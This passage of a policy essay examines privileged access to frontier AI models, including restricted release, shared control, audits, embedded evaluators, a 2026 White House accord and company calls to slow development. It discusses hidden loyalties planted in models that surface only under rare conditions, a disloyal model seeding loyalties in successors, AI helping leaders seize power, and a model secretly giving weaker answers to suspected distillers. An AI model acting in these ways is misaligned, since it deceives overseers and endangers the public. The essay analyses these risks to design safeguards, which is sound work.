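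Preserving values that seem good is risky too. MacAskill thinks the American founders may turn out to have influenced the very distant future, if a victorious United States builds their liberal ideas into institutions that AI enforces. But the Constitution they wrote protected slavery, and Madison enslaved people. Americans ended slavery through a civil war and then an amendment. An AI system that faithfully enforced the original Constitution, and consulted a perfect copy of Madison in difficult cases, might have prevented both the war and the amendment.

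## Whether privilege can be limited without spreading dangerous capabilities

Someone who holds a uniquely powerful AI tool may refuse to give it up, so it would be safer if nobody ever had exclusive control of one. The simplest way to prevent exclusive control is to release all models to everyone, but then attackers get them too. If a developer restricts a dangerous model instead, whoever decides on access gains power over everyone who wants to use the model.

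The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) points out that even a small risk of misuse adds up as more people adopt a model. If each user independently has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a disaster with it, the chance of at least one disaster is 0.02 per cent a year among 200 users and 63 per cent among a million. Restricting access to the 200 greatly reduces this danger, but the calculation leaves out anything they might do to people who don't have the model.

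### Restricting models to vetted users

The best argument for restricting access is that a developer can widen it later but cannot take back an open-weight model. Delaying wider access also gives software maintainers time to fix their software, as it did in Project Glasswing.

Governments can also regulate a few laboratories more easily than millions of users. Many harmful uses of AI are already crimes, but the police usually have to find the criminals one at a time, after the harm is done. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes preventive rules for the most advanced systems but not for narrow ones, such as software that processes insurance claims.

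The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories, few enough for the government to assess their models itself. If each laboratory released four major models a year and each assessment took 30 days, officials would be running fewer than two assessments at a time, on average.

However, the institute examines a framework under which CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, would evaluate every frontier model before release but could not block any of them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. An understaffed agency would therefore provide little protection, even if it had only a few laboratories to watch.

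Vetting users also shuts out honest people. Suppose 100,000 people apply for a model with few safeguards, and 100 of them are attackers. A check that is right about 95 per cent of each group would admit five attackers and refuse about 5,000 honest applicants, so 98 per cent of its refusals would be mistakes.

### Releasing models widely and strengthening defences

The Stimson Center thinks restriction delays the spread of dangerous capabilities too briefly to justify the power it gives to companies and officials. In June 2026 it cited an estimate that open models were six to nine months behind the frontier, and concluded that an open model with Mythos's capabilities would be widely available within a year. It would rather spend the time and money on repairing software. Mythos can find flaws, but maintainers already struggle to fix the ones people report, and the Trump administration had proposed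 cutting $700 million from the budget of the agency responsible for civilian cybersecurity.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist and co-founder of the software company Databricks, is more concerned about who makes the decisions. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it secretly gave weaker answers to users who seemed to be distilling the model. Researchers protested, and within days Anthropic made the safeguard visible. Konwinski mainly objects that the company assumed the decision was its to make. He warns of a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can work on the best models only if a few companies let them.

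He accepts that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons, and he does not want openness at all costs. He proposes a research commons with public and philanthropic money, large amounts of computing power and access to the best models. A larger number of independent researchers could then find mistakes that a company had missed. He concedes that the commons could not match the largest companies' budgets. It would also have to choose which researchers to admit, so it would enlarge the privileged group without abolishing it.

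The case for wide release is strongest for software, where one repair can protect everyone who installs it. It is much weaker for biological weapons, because even a quickly designed vaccine takes months to test, manufacture and distribute. The Stimson Center's evidence about slow repairs also supports a delay, since attackers would benefit first if everyone got the model at once. The Center acknowledges that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

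### Restricting models but sharing control

A compromise is to keep a dangerous model from the public but prevent any one person or organisation from controlling it. Forethought recommends that developers share their best capabilities with several independent parties. These might include a legislature's technical staff, an outside research institute and a competing company.

Each additional organisation that holds a copy of the model is another place it could be stolen from. If five organisations each had an independent 2 per cent chance per year of having their copy stolen, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be almost 10 per cent. A developer could reduce this risk by running the model on its own computers and letting the other organisations use it remotely, but the developer could then cut off their access.

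People can share control of a model without spreading its dangerous capabilities, because they can vote on how to use it without having a copy. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress approve major government AI systems in roughly the way the Senate confirms senior officials. A president who wanted to replace thousands of civil servants with AI would first need Congress's consent. This is a promising check on AI workforces loyal to the president, but it would be much weaker if the president's allies controlled Congress. It could also delay an urgent deployment that nearly everyone supported.

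### Countries that lose access

Sharing control within the United States would not help a country that depends on American models. In *Cut Off*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, gives three reasons to expect access to become scarce. Developers and governments will restrict models for security. Computing power will be short, because each additional customer uses chips that could serve someone else. Once the American government controls access, it may use that control as leverage in unrelated matters, such as trade negotiations.

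He imagines that a new model would go first to American security agencies, next to trusted American companies and perhaps a few foreign ones, and then to other customers who pass strict checks. Everyone else would get limited products, often without enough computing power to use them well. By then, the next model would already be going through the same stages.

The June directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that Washington could cut off foreigners' access overnight, although it cited security rather than trade. So far the public has usually received strong models within months, which is better than Leicht's forecast. A delay of months could still hurt a country whose hospitals or banks faced attackers with a newer model.

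Leicht's remedies include better defences, more data centres, and some ability to build models outside the United States. He also suggests that allied countries offer American companies cheap electricity for data centres in exchange for guaranteed access. A country could cut off the power if a company broke its promise, which would give the company a reason to lobby against any US government order to break it. This arrangement might deter a slow change of policy, but it would have done little in June, when Anthropic disabled both models at once.

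### What each safeguard would stop

The main proposals deal with different abuses, and each has a weakness that another might cover.

| Safeguard | What it would stop | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published access criteria, with appeals | Companies or officials rewarding allies and punishing critics | Officials withhold their evidence on security grounds |
| Access for several independent bodies | One holder having capabilities that nobody else can study or match | A body leaks the model or sides with the holder |
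| Evaluators inside companies | Executives concealing dangerous models or broken promises | Evaluators cannot see how executives use the models |
| Audits of models, training data and code | Hidden loyalties | The loyalty appears only under rare conditions |
| Several AI suppliers for governments | One company controlling a state's essential systems | The suppliers all build on the same model |
| AI that refuses to help with unlawful seizures of power | A leader replacing people who would have refused | The leader has the AI retrained, or the law is unclear |

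Forethought recommends audits, several suppliers, AI that refuses some requests, and closer outside oversight, which evaluators working inside companies could provide. An auditor who only asks the model questions could easily miss a hidden loyalty. If one prompt in a million reveals it, 10,000 random prompts have only about a 1 per cent chance of finding it. Forethought wants auditors to examine the training data and code too, because whoever planted the loyalty might have left traces there.

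It also recommends that models doing AI research refuse to bypass security or plant a hidden loyalty in a later model, which would make it harder for one disloyal model to produce another. Security should work against a company's own senior executives too, so that a chief executive could not secretly run a model without safeguards. In the armed forces, no single person should direct enough AI systems to carry out a coup.

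The hardest part of training an AI to refuse unlawful requests is deciding what counts as unlawful. A president who ignores a court may claim that the court exceeded its powers, and an AI instructed to obey the law would need a rule about whose interpretation to follow. Whoever wrote that rule would greatly influence the outcome. Publishing the rule would at least let voters and legislators object before a crisis.

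A leader who wanted more power might also try to remove these safeguards. Forethought acknowledges this but says some safeguards would be outside any one person's control. It adds that leaders may never consider a coup unless they see a clear opportunity, so even imperfect safeguards could prevent an attempt.

### The White House accord and the laws on audits

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes the text, each company promised to:

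- monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
- have an internal team check that the controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess them;
- give an independent committee of its board responsibility for overseeing the work.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. The text says only that it may make sense to turn the promises into law later. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*), so each company could choose a lenient auditor.

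The accord does little about privileged control, because none of its four promises concerns who may use a model. The companies promised controls to make sure their technology behaves as intended, but a model that helped its owner gain power would be behaving as intended. An honest board committee that learned a chief executive was misusing a model might still stop the misuse.

Illinois has an AI audit law, which can bind companies in a way the accord cannot. But Congress could pass a law that overrides state rules. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, warn that licensing AI models could also face challenges under the Constitution's protection of free speech and under administrative law, though they do not think these challenges rule out regulation.

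The European Commission has stronger powers. Under the AI Act, it can now demand access to a general-purpose model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and require the developer to withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, these powers mainly concern models on the European market, so they may not cover a model that an American company keeps for its own research. Privileged access could be greatest with such models.

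### Evaluators inside the companies

Outsiders began to see more of Anthropic's internal models in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), had announced in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that the company would give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports.

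By October 15, six METR employees had office space, company computers and access to internal systems at Anthropic, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly challenge these redactions without revealing what was redacted. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

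Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic wants evaluators to own no shares in the company and be financially independent of it. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own evaluators, and Reuters reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November assessment, which showed how much that control could matter.

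In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a frontier laboratory. He says large banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of experience to draw on. He still prefers six evaluators to none, but thinks Anthropic should add more as its models become more capable. Zvi Mowshowitz also welcomes the evaluators in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, but thinks the companies have not given them the full access they promised.

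METR also can't see customer data, which would hold much of the evidence of what a government or company does with a less restricted model. Its evaluators see roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see, so an executive who hid his use of a model from those teams could probably hide it from METR too.

### The statements of 30 November 2026

On November 30, Anthropic and OpenAI each called for new limits on AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He instead outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a general requirement that safety keep pace with capability.

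The last of these could include "blocking the training or deployment" of models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026) reported that Amodei had asked in June for government power to block or reverse releases. The November proposal goes further because it would also let the government stop a model that a company never intended to sell.

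The power he proposed in June applied to four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026) adds that he wanted guarantees against political favouritism. But the proposed power would not cover a company or president who uses an obedient model to take over a government, unless the plan involves one of the four risks.

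For the speed limit, Amodei asked Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to train later ones, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own trial will last only 14 days.

Suppose a company finishes a new model every 120 days. With a 14-day wait, the newest model can help with research for 88 per cent of that time. A 90-day wait would reduce that to 25 per cent. If research feedback shortened the cycle to 90 days, a 90-day wait would prevent each model from helping to build its immediate successor. The rule would therefore slow companies more as their cycles shortened, though they could keep using older models during the wait.

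Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress was too slow. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that the company had moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Smaller-scale research continued and will make up for some of the lost time.

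In September, Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that Anthropic was committing only to let others watch, and that slowing down depended on other companies. The November delay partly answers that criticism. A joint slowdown remains harder because, in Amodei's view, competitors would need an antitrust exemption to agree on one.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, propose limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, starting with the ability to monitor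 what their models do.

Altman and Brockman suggest basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to each token that came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one tenth would have a perplexity of 10, and a lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity is useful for comparing models on the same text. But language models already predict text better than people do, so perplexity alone doesn't measure how far a model exceeds people at planning or persuasion, which matter more for seizing power.

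A limit of this kind could also reduce the danger of privileged control, since no holder could have a model that exceeds it. But it would have to cover models that companies use only internally, and somebody would have to check that companies complied. The statement does not specify a numerical limit or who would enforce it. Altman himself called it a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

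Neither proposal was law at the start of December. The Business Times reported that Democratic victories in the November elections had made safety legislation more likely, but in September Trump had rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown.

### Whether the rules would protect incumbents

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that would keep out competitors. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, replied that the company's leaders sincerely believe in the danger. He may be right, but a company can be sincere and still benefit from a rule that hurts its rivals.

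Blaze Media's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) gives a more specific reason for suspicion, which is that large companies can absorb the cost of rules and influence standards more easily than newcomers can. If compliance cost $50 million a year, it would add 1 per cent to a $5 billion budget and 50 per cent to a $100 million one. The obvious remedy is to exempt everyone below the frontier, as the Carnegie Endowment's approach would. A company that wants to reach the frontier already needs billions of dollars, so the cost of compliance alone would rarely keep it out.

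Influence over standards is a more serious problem. The companies that signed the White House accord agreed to develop standards together, which gives them a chance to write rules that suit their own methods. Amodei's plan would limit the benefit to incumbents in other ways. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that complying with regulation should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm caused by its negligence.

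Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, is more worried about the regulator. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he complains that Amodei has a plan for controlling AI but none for controlling the officials who could shut it down. This complaint is unfair to the June proposal, which asked for guarantees against arbitrary decisions. But such guarantees are hard to enforce against a government that claims to be acting in an emergency.

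The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning research organisation in Washington, thinks no president should have sole control over frontier models. It wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, under clear procedures. Published tests, a time limit and a right of appeal would have given Anthropic more protection than it had against the June directive. The appeal would also have to be fast, because the leading companies are rarely six months ahead of one another, and a court took that long to issue its final ruling in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.
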